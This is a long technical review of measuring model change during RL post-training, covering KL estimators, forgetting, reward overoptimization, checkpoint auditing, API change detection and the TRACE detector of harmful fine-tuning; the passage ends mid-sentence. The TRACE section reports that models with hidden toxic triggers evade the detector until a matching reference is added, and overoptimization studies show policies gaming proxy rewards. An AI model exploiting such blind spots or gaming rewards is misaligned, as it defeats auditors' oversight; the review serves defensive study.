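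A pretrained model's width is fixed, so a developer can't tune the learning rate on a narrower copy. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, instead tests a form of depth by training only the last k blocks. If each block contributes equally, one step at learning rate α improves the objective in proportion to αk, so the best rate should fall as 1/k. Without a 32-bit master copy of the weights, the share of the update that survives rounding is also roughly proportional to α, so the improvement is proportional to α²k and the best rate should fall only as 1/√k.

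Supervised and preference training on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters roughly matched both predictions. For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics with GRPO for 100 steps, with 2,048 answers per step. The best learning rate fell with the number of trained blocks, k, as k<sup>−0.80</sup> with a master copy and k<sup>−0.57</sup> without one. By these fits, the best rate for training all 32 blocks is about a sixteenth of the one-block rate with a master copy and a seventh without one. The exponents are approximate because several neighbouring rates produced almost the same reward. The experiment also varied the number of trained blocks within one model rather than comparing shallow models with deep ones.

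These experiments measured which learning rate worked best, not the alignment ratio. Reinforcement learning gradients are noisy and each batch contains many tokens, so under Kosson and colleagues' model the ratio would be near 1 at any width. In that case, the same relative update changes a layer's output by roughly the same amount at any width. If μP's assumption holds instead, the same relative update changes the output of a layer of width 8,192 about 2.8 times as much as that of a layer of width 1,024.

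## Measuring the change in outputs instead of weights

A weight change of a given relative size can alter one network's outputs much more than another's. Comparing the output probabilities directly avoids this problem. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy that starts as π<sub>0</sub> and becomes π, it has two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

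Each sum runs over every possible output y. The first, called forward KL here, averages over outputs of the starting policy, and the second, reverse KL, averages over outputs of the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Both are zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

In the two-action example, one reward moved the first action's probability from 0.500 to 0.525 and the second's from 0.500 to 0.475. The forward KL is

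$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.525}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.475}\approx-0.0244+0.0256\approx 0.00125 \text{ nats}$$

The reverse KL is also about 0.00125. The two directions separate as the change grows.

| First action's probability after training | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.731 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.999 | 2.76 | 0.685 |

Forward KL grows without limit as the policy abandons an action it used to take half the time, whereas reverse KL cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.693) in this example. So figures from two papers that use different directions are interchangeable only when the changes are small.

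### From one token to a whole answer

The log-probability of a language model's answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL between two models can be computed token by token. The KL per answer is the KL between their next-token probabilities, summed over the positions in an answer and averaged over answers from the first-named policy. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the KL per token. A KL of 0.001 nats per token amounts to 0.1 nats over a 100-token answer and 1 nat over a 1,000-token answer.

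No program can sum over every possible answer, so researchers estimate KL from samples. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the usual procedure, which estimates reverse KL: generate answers with the trained policy, score the same tokens under both models, and sum the differences in log-probability over each answer. Generating the answers with the starting policy and reversing the subtraction estimates forward KL.

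The simple estimate is noisy. In the two-action example, each sample from the starting policy gives either −0.049 or +0.051, though the true KL is 0.00125. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the KL would take about 160,000 samples.

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares this estimator, k<sub>1</sub>, with two alternatives. Here, r is the probability of a sampled output under the other policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The last two columns give the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate, as a multiple of the true KL, for two pairs of normal distributions.

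| Estimator | Formula | Values in the two-action example | True KL 0.005 | True KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k<sub>1</sub> | −log r | −0.049 or 0.051 | 20 | 2 |
| k<sub>2</sub> | ½(log r)² | 0.00119 or 0.00132 | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| k<sub>3</sub> | (r − 1) − log r | 0.00121 or 0.00129 | 1.42 | 1.7 |

The average of r − 1 is zero, so adding it to k<sub>1</sub> leaves the average unchanged and cancels much of the noise. The second estimator is biased by 0.2% in the first test and 25% in the second.

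The third estimator works less well on whole answers from models that have moved far apart. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and measured a KL of 6.76 nats from its starting version (*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, 2025). With one sample per prompt, the simple estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16. The third estimator's standard deviation was 2.54, and its average was too low, at 6.28. Occasionally the trained model wrote a negative review that had been far more probable before training, which made r very large.

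Their own method samples an answer, then computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position. The estimate is unbiased and never negative. Its standard deviation was 0.11, so the method needs about half as many samples as the simple estimator.

PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that k<sub>3</sub> is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy in question. On other text, such as a fixed set of human-written answers, k<sub>3</sub> estimates neither direction of KL.

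### Fisher information connects outputs to weights

For a small change Δ in the weights, the new log-probability of an output is approximately

$$\log\pi(y)\approx\log\pi_0(y)+g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

where g is the gradient of the log-probability and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Averaged over the starting policy's outputs, g is zero, because the probabilities must always sum to 1. For the same reason, the average of H is minus the average of gg<sup>⊤</sup>. This last average is the Fisher information matrix, F. Substituting it into the definition of forward KL gives

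$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot\Delta)^2\big]$$

For a small weight change, KL is therefore approximately half the squared change, with each direction in weight space weighted by how strongly it affects the log-probabilities. Schulman points out that this holds whichever distribution comes first in the KL.

In the two-action policy, g is (0.5, −0.5) for the first action and (−0.5, 0.5) for the second, so

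$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

With Δ = (0.05, −0.05), Δ<sup>⊤</sup>FΔ is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, and half of that is 0.00125, the same as the direct calculation.

Unlike a plain norm, the KL stays the same after rewriting the network. In the earlier version that stores each logit as a tenth of its value, the weight change is a tenth as large but the entries of F are a hundred times as large, so the KL is again 0.00125. Adding 1,000 to both logits has a very large norm but a KL of exactly zero.

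The formula also gives a baseline for noise. If Δ is independent noise with variance s² in each weight, the expected KL is ½s² times the trace of F. For the two-action policy, a random change of norm 0.071 gives 0.000625 nats on average. The rewarded step produced twice as much because it lay entirely in the direction that affects the output.

For a model with 8 billion weights, F has 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, too many to store. Measuring KL from the outputs is usually easier, and it is still valid for large changes, where the approximation fails.

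### KL as a predictor of forgetting

In September 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues made a strong case for measuring outputs. They trained a small image network on a new task, labeling digits as odd or even, using reinforcement learning and several sets of supervised labels. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions could reach the same accuracy. They collected about 500 checkpoints per method and tested how well a quadratic curve in each measure of change fitted the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing.

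| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Hidden activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
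| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The result held for both reinforcement learning and supervised training, whose checkpoints fell on the same curve. Supervised training also caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used labels constructed to reach perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. This is better evidence than a correlation alone.

The Fisher-weighted change approximates KL, but it may have scored low because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task and KL on inputs from the new one. Many of the changes were also probably too large for the approximation to hold.

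The weaker fit of 71% for language models came from training Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use and measuring forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The researchers also trained a robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. When both methods performed similarly on the new tasks, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to training on the model's own answers, which keeps the policy close to where it started. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO.

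The October 2025 paper *Retaining by Doing* also reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Its results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct help explain why the paper's correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52. "Self-generated" means supervised training on correct answers from the initial model, and "external" means training on correct answers from a larger Llama model.

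| Training task | Method | Forward KL | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-generated answers | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| Instruction following | External answers | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Instruction following | GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| General knowledge | Self-generated answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | External answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| General knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
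| Countdown | Self-generated answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | External answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Within each task, GRPO had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting. KL predicted forgetting less reliably between the two supervised methods. Across six comparisons, including those on a Llama model, the method with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four. KL is even less reliable for comparing different tasks. GRPO on Countdown had nearly 12 times the KL of self-generated training on general knowledge, but caused a loss of 0.9 points, compared with 14.0 for the self-generated training.

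The two papers are compatible if KL predicts forgetting well for one starting model and one new task but its relation to forgetting differs from task to task. The estimates in *Retaining by Doing* used only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the reversals.

### A few tokens carry most of the shift

Training changes an answer unevenly, which averages hide. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, March 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO. The team compared next-token probabilities before and after training at every position in each trained model's answers to AIME mathematics problems.

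The team used Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. It averages the KL from each model to their midpoint. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate an average. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Larger shifts were most common near the start of an answer and, to a lesser extent, near the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

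To test whether the divergent positions mattered, the team had the original model write the answers but used the trained model's token wherever the two diverged strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer, about 4%, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model's accuracy. In the opposite experiment, inserting 29 tokens from the original model into each of the trained model's answers lowered accuracy back to about 8%. DAPO's larger gain, from 8% to about 44%, required 280 replacements.

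Two systems with the same average KL can have changed in very different ways. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 shift by 0.5 nats and the rest not at all. The average is 0.01 nats per token, the same as if every token had shifted by 0.01. If the model then adds 1,000 unchanged tokens of routine calculation, the average falls to 0.005, although the same 20 tokens have shifted by the same amounts and the total is still 10 nats per answer.

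A large divergence also doesn't prove that a token matters, since training may have changed only a habit of wording. The replacement experiments provide evidence about importance that KL alone can't.

### The square root of KL as a distance

Since KL grows with the square of a small weight change, its square root behaves like a distance. In the two-action example, a reward of 10 instead of 1 moves the logits ten times as far. KL rises 96-fold, from 0.00125 to 0.120, while its square root rises 9.8-fold.

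Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this distance to study what happens when a policy learns from an imperfect reward model. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the data for smaller proxy models. As policies optimised the proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of reverse KL, the gold score followed

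$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, even though no weight changes at all.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without raising the score. The two methods matched more closely when compared by proxy score. KL was more comparable within one method, where policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL.

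*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods, such as DPO, that train no separate reward model. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on what a given KL can achieve. If rewards under the starting policy follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then for any positive number t, a policy with a reverse KL of K can raise the average reward by at most

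$$\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

With the best choice of t, this limit becomes σ√(2K), so raising the average reward by two standard deviations takes at least 2 nats. The same limit holds for rewards between 0 and 1 if σ is set to 0.5. If the first of the two actions earns 1 and the second earns 0, the step from 0.500 to 0.525 raises the average reward by 0.025. The limit is 0.5 × √0.0025 = 0.025, so the step gained almost as much reward as its KL allows. If a policy has a large KL but gains little reward, most of that KL came from changes that did little to raise the reward.

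Their second limit is that the achievable gain grows only as the square root of log M, where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation, though a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxy model. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the tests don't show how much reward reinforcement learning gains for a given KL.

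Developers have become less likely to control KL during training. According to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 contain no penalty for moving away from a reference model, and Kimi K3's doesn't keep a reference model. For such systems, someone has to measure KL separately, using saved checkpoints.

### Why KL figures from two systems may not match

KL has the same unit in every system and doesn't change when someone rewrites a network without changing its outputs, but its value depends on the prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task. *GFT* (2026) follows them and uses the training data, while *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses tasks that the model should have retained. If a model trained on mathematics changed only its mathematical answers, its KL would be high on the new task and low on the tasks it should have retained. The choice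 of prompts can even affect which method appears to change a model more, as it did for evolution strategies and GRPO.

The per-token figure depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If one system splits an answer into 100 tokens and another into 150, a change of 3 nats is 0.03 nats per token in the first and 0.02 in the second. The tokeniser has little effect on the total per answer. A token-by-token KL directly between the two systems is undefined, because Amini and colleagues' definition requires both models to use the same set of tokens.

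Totals have the opposite weakness, since they grow with answer length when the change is spread over many tokens. If training makes a model's answers longer, reverse KL sums the changes over the new, longer answers, while forward KL sums them over the old, shorter ones.

The same change in logits also changes a model's outputs much less if the starting policy has low entropy, meaning it is already confident in its choices. With two actions, for example, widening the gap between their logits by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.00125 if both start at a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.00005 if one starts at 0.99.

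The starting success rate sets a minimum KL for learning a task. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof implies that a policy with starting success rate p needs a reverse KL of at least −log p to succeed every time. That is 0.69 nats for a model that starts at 50% and 3.0 nats for one that starts at 5%. If both models reach a perfect score with the minimum KL, the second model's KL is still about four times the first's.

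An average can hide changes in rare behaviours. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand without changing the relative probabilities of all other answers. The forward KL is 0.0010 nats, less than in the two-action example, and the reverse KL is 0.0059 nats. If the behaviour appears only on one prompt in a million, a change of 10 nats on that prompt adds 0.00001 nats to the average across prompts.

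### Making the figures more comparable

The simplest remedy is to test both systems on the same published set of prompts, with the same sampling temperature and length limit. The set should cover the trained tasks, unrelated tasks and situations in which a rare behaviour of concern would appear, and results should be reported separately for each group. For very rare behaviours, estimating their frequency before and after training is more informative than KL.

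Reports should give the KL per answer, the direction in which it was computed, and the average answer length, so that readers can work out the KL per token. They should also give the share of positions with a large divergence, which would help show whether training changed a few positions a lot or shifted all of them slightly. The starting model's entropy and success rate would help readers judge how much KL the task required. Where possible, reports should calculate KL exactly at each position instead of estimating it from single tokens, and include a standard error.

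A noise baseline is also useful because the same weights can give slightly different probabilities in the program that trains a model and the one that generates its answers. Running the starting model in both programs shows how much KL comes from the software alone.

Researchers could also compare how much reward or forgetting each system shows at equal KL. Lambert describes how the first work on training language models from human feedback adjusted the penalty during training to keep KL near a target, so that runs with different random seeds ended at the same value. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that comparing at equal KL works better between models of different sizes trained by one method than between different methods.

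All these measurements require token probabilities from both the starting and the trained model, which developers of closed models often do not provide.

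## Comparing systems when the update rule is unknown

Suppose an auditor has two checkpoints of a language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, but no record of how the training program worked. The auditor can't tell from the checkpoints how large the rewards were, because different combinations of reward and update rule can produce the same weights.

For example, under plain SGD, the two-action policy takes the same first step, (0.05, −0.05), with an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 as with an advantage of 2 and a learning rate of 0.05. Both runs now have the same weights, so if they use the same random numbers, they sample the same action next and take the same second step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the final weights are identical. This also holds for a model with billions of weights, provided that reward is the only term in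 the objective and the program uses neither weight decay nor gradient clipping.

Under Adam, two runs with the same learning rate take nearly identical steps even if one run's gradients are all 100 times as large as the other's. The constant ε leaves a small difference, about 1% for a weight whose typical gradient was 10<sup>−6</sup>. Over a long run, such differences can change which answers the model samples, so the final weights may drift apart. Even then, an auditor who sees only the weights can't tell which run had the larger gradients.

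The table lists the records that would separate the runs in each pair.

| Record | SGD: advantages doubled, learning rate halved | Adam: gradients 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before and after | Identical | Nearly identical |
| Learning rate | Half | Same |
| Gradient norms | Double | 100 times as large |
| Adam's running average of squared gradients | Does not apply | 10,000 times as large |

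Training programs often save Adam's running averages so that they can resume an interrupted run, but developers rarely publish them. Even with these averages, determining the size of the rewards requires a log of the rewards, because a gradient can be large for other reasons. The log is especially necessary under GRPO, which removes the reward's scale before computing the gradient.

Two models with identical weights behave identically, so no test of the finished models can show whether their rewards differed in strength during training.

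### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and full training logs | Displacement, path length, gradients and rewards | Little |
| Both checkpoints | Displacement, and KL on any prompts | Path length and reward scale |
| Final weights only | Current behaviour | Any change, until the auditor finds the starting model |
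| Outputs from before and after training | Change in behaviour on the tested prompts | Any weight change |
| Current outputs only | Current behaviour | Any change |

An auditor who has both checkpoints can measure the displacement between them, which gives a lower limit on path length but no upper limit. The auditor also can't calculate how far noise alone would have moved the weights, because that calculation requires the learning rate and the number of steps.

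An auditor who has only the final weights must first find the model that training started from and check the match using cosine similarity. If the developer never released that model, the auditor cannot determine from the final weights how far training moved them.

### Detecting changes in a served model

Most users reach commercial models through an API, which lets other programs send prompts and receive answers. The company can change the model behind the API without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes. The method sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request alongside others. The method therefore averages the log-probabilities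 from several replies on each date and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. It works even if the earlier model is no longer available, as long as someone recorded that model's replies to the same prompt.

The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five open models, including versions changed by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. The table compares three methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

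| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled text | 0.670 | $146 |

The first two methods differ in AUROC by less than the margin of error, but they clearly differ in the resources they need. The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters were harder to detect, which the researchers attribute to their smaller weight changes. After one step, an adapter had changed the smallest model's weights about 1/3,000 as much as full fine-tuning had.

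The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. The method can't distinguish retraining from a change in hardware or software. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

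*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs only the output tokens. It also proves that the best possible test's ability to detect a small weight change Δ from the first token of an answer depends only on the number of samples multiplied by Δ<sup>⊤</sup>FΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for the prompt. Half of Δ<sup>⊤</sup>FΔ is approximately the KL divergence between the first-token distributions before and after the change.

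In the two-action example, Δ<sup>⊤</sup>FΔ is 0.0025, so detecting the shift from 0.500 to 0.525 with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss takes about 4,300 samples. A change of the same norm that raises both logits equally is undetectable with any number of samples.

How easy a change is to detect also depends on the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Suppose two tokens are tied and training raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, which is very hard to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 0.5 to 0.99995, and a few samples are enough to detect the change. If one token had instead led by a full logit, the model would output it every time at the low temperature before and after training, and the same change would be undetectable.

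The method therefore searches for prompts with near-ties by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce different tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts for most of the endpoints they tested. Because it uses near-ties, the method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparing sampled text, but its results are a poor measure of how large a change is. At a near-tie, a tiny weight change can switch the output completely, so two systems' results would depend on how close each one's ties were.

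### Inferring the learning rule

An auditor who could identify the update rule from the network itself might be able to recover some of the missing information. Neuroscientists have studied this problem because they don't know which rule the brain uses to change its connections. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 artificial networks on image and speech tasks with four learning rules: Adam, SGD with momentum, feedback alignment and information alignment. The last two don't require the network to send errors backwards through exact copies of its forward connections, a step that seems biologically implausible.

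The researchers saved each network 21 times during training and calculated summary statistics of its weights and activations, such as the norm, the median and the variance. They trained classifiers to identify the update rule from these statistics. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The paper plots the accuracies without giving numbers, but it reports that the best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), hardly ever confused one rule with another. The classifiers confused Adam with SGD more often than they confused the two biologically motivated rules with each other.

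Accuracy fell only slightly on network designs that were not in the classifier's training data. It fell further on some new kinds of task, especially when the classifier was trained only on networks that used labelled data and tested on networks trained without labels. It also fell when the classifier was trained on one third of the networks' training period and tested on another. Measurements spread widely over training worked better than the same number taken close together. An auditor with only the first and last checkpoints has much less information.

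The classifier also had to distinguish only four rules, all of which were in its labelled training examples, and none of the networks learned from rewards. Even with a perfect classifier, the auditor would not know the reward's strength. If it correctly identified Adam, for example, the auditor could still infer almost nothing about the scale of the gradients from the weights.

In *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) tried to tell supervised learning from reinforcement learning without using labelled examples of either. They simulated an experiment in which an animal controls a cursor with its brain activity. The experimenter knows exactly how each neuron's activity moves the cursor and can change this mapping, which forces the animal to relearn the task.

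In their model of supervised learning, the network uses an internal estimate of the mapping to assign each neuron its share of the error. The estimate is imperfect, so the activity changes in a predictably skewed direction. In their model of reinforcement learning, the network's activity varies randomly, and variations that earn more reward are strengthened. On average, the activity changes in the direction given by the true mapping. The researchers predicted the change in activity under each rule and chose the rule whose predicted direction was closer to the observed one.

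The method identified the correct rule over a wide range of simulated conditions, though the main results compare correlations and don't give a percentage of correct identifications. It failed when the network's internal estimate was close to the true mapping, because the two predictions are then nearly the same. It also misidentified networks trained by reinforcement learning when they received strong feedback about the cursor's position. For supervised networks, it was unreliable when the random variation in their activity was confined to a few dimensions.

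The method would probably not work on language models. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compute their gradients with the network's exact weights, so neither has the skew that the test relies on. The comparison also ignores magnitude by design, so a network whose activity changed ten times as much in the same direction would get the same score.

### TRACE infers the kind of training, not its strength

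Auditors can also estimate whether supervised fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests, using TRACE, a method introduced in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. TRACE requires the model's weights and a trusted copy of the base model, but no outputs or training data.

The auditor first fine-tunes several copies of the base model on harmful compliance, several on refusals and several on harmless tasks. Averaging the weight changes from harmful training gives a harmful reference, μ<sub>C</sub>. Averaging those from refusals and harmless tasks, with equal weight for each, gives a non-harmful reference, μ<sub>N</sub>. The auditor then finds the combination of the two that best matches the unknown model's weight change:

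$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

The coefficients γ<sub>C</sub> and γ<sub>N</sub> can't be negative. The score s<sub>H</sub> leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0% to 100% harmful examples. The score ranked the resulting models almost perfectly by the share of harmful examples in their training data, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. The next table compares the score's AUROC with that of the Frobenius norm of the weight change.

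| Test | Norm of the weight change | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Same data source and settings as the references | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Same harmful prompts, answered with compliance or refusal | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Harmful data from a different source | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Entirely new data | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The test with matched prompts is the most informative, because only the target answers differ. The norm did better than chance but far worse than TRACE, which uses the direction of the change.

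TRACE can't measure strength, because the size of the update cancels out of its score. If γ<sub>C</sub> is 0.3 and γ<sub>N</sub> is 0.1, the score is 0.75. A weight change ten times as large raises them to 3 and 1, but the score is still 0.75. The score also changed little in the experiments. Quadrupling the number of examples, while holding the share of harmful examples and the number of steps constant, changed it by only about 0.01 to 0.02 on average. An auditor could report γ<sub>C</sub> on its own, but it grows with the displacement, so it has all the same problems as a measure of strength.

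The scores are also hard to compare between systems. Each base model needs its own references, and the range of scores differed between base models, so the researchers calculated rank correlations and AUROCs separately for each one. The choice of references limits what the method can detect. On models with a hidden trigger for toxic answers, the AUROC was 0.23, well below chance, and rose to 0.72 when the researchers added a reference for such triggers. They tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work.

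### Episodes, compute and bits

When the update rule is unknown, an outsider may have to rely on what a developer discloses about the amount of training. The simplest figure is the number of episodes, or scored attempts. If a reward was never used in training, it had no direct effect on the weights. Otherwise, the number of episodes limits how many rewards could have had an effect, but not how far each one moved the weights. To calculate a limit on how far the weights moved, an outsider would also need to know the optimiser, its settings and the number of steps.

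Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, gives a looser limit. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six more. A budget of 10<sup>22</sup> operations therefore allows a model with 8 billion weights to learn from at most about 156 billion tokens, or 156 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. The budget does not limit displacement, since a run uses the same compute even if its learning rate is zero. More compute also does not guarantee a larger change in behaviour. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, evolution strategies used more computation than GRPO but changed the model's answers on the trained puzzle less.

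Regulators use compute because developers can estimate it without analysing the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model generally takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't determine that figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for models considered to pose systemic risk. A short run of reinforcement learning could fall far below this threshold and still change a model's behaviour substantially.

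Information theory gives a stricter limit. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, and only 0.29 bits on average if the model passes one time in twenty. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries at most about 3.5 bits. If the starting weights, prompts, random numbers and program are fixed, N pass/fail rewards can lead to at most 2<sup>N</sup> different final models. Pass/fail rewards for the 156 million answers in the example therefore carry at most 156 million bits, about 0.1% of the 128 billion bits needed to store 8 billion weights in bf16.

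This upper bound is correct, but it limits only how many different models the rewards could select, and those models can still be far apart. One hundred pass/fail rewards can't reliably teach a model a random 1,000-bit password, but a single reward can make an action almost certain. In the two-action policy, a reward of 1 with a learning rate of 10 moves the logits to (5, −5) and raises the action's probability from 0.5 to 0.99995. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same one-bit reward raises it to 0.525.

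| Proxy | What it limits | Its relation to weight change or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Number of episodes | How many rewards could have had an effect | May correlate with it among runs with similar settings |
| Training compute | How many episodes the developer could have run | A weaker correlation, since cost per episode also varies |
| Bits of reward | How many different models the rewards could have selected | No limit on the size of the change |

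### Does the strength of a reward matter morally?

Some writers ask whether rewards and punishments could be good or bad for the system that receives them. If so, comparing reward strength between systems might be part of comparing their welfare. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that present-day reinforcement learning agents deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral consideration. Tomasik treats sentience as a matter of degree and points to similarities between these agents and animal brains, where bursts of dopamine track the difference between expected and received reward.

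Tomasik doubts that reward numbers show how well off an agent is. If an agent lives for a fixed number of steps and every reward is zero or negative, adding a large constant to each reward makes them all positive but leaves the best course of action unchanged. It seems absurd to Tomasik that this could turn suffering into happiness. The zero point could be the level below which the agent would choose to end its life early, but this works only if its lifespan can vary. Tomasik finds it more plausible to ask whether the agent is avoiding something or seeking it, though this is unclear for a program that balances a pole, which could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

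Tomasik also separates liking from learning. Pleasure may correspond to the reward, while learning depends on the prediction error, so a fully expected reward could be pleasant without changing the agent. On this view, a weight change is a poor measure of pleasure, even within one agent.

Tomasik suggests that, per learning update, a fruit fly might matter thousands of times as much as a simple learning algorithm, though he says the number is made up. Since a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, the algorithms on a student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. But a learning update is not a standard unit, because a training program can use the same 256 answers for one update or split them into four batches for four updates.

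Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a formula and set aside whether the agent consciously feels anything. They define an agent's happiness at each step as

$$r + \gamma V' - V$$

where r is the reward, V is the total future reward the agent expected before the step, V′ is what it expects afterwards, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. This is the temporal-difference error, which many algorithms use as an estimate of the advantage. An agent is happy when things go better than it expected. One that understands its environment perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however large its rewards.

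Daswani and Leike wanted the measure to be unaffected by the scale of the rewards and comparable between agents. It fully achieves neither. If a developer replaces every reward r with cr + d, where c is positive, and the agent learns the new values, each expected total V becomes cV + d/(1 − γ). The new happiness is then

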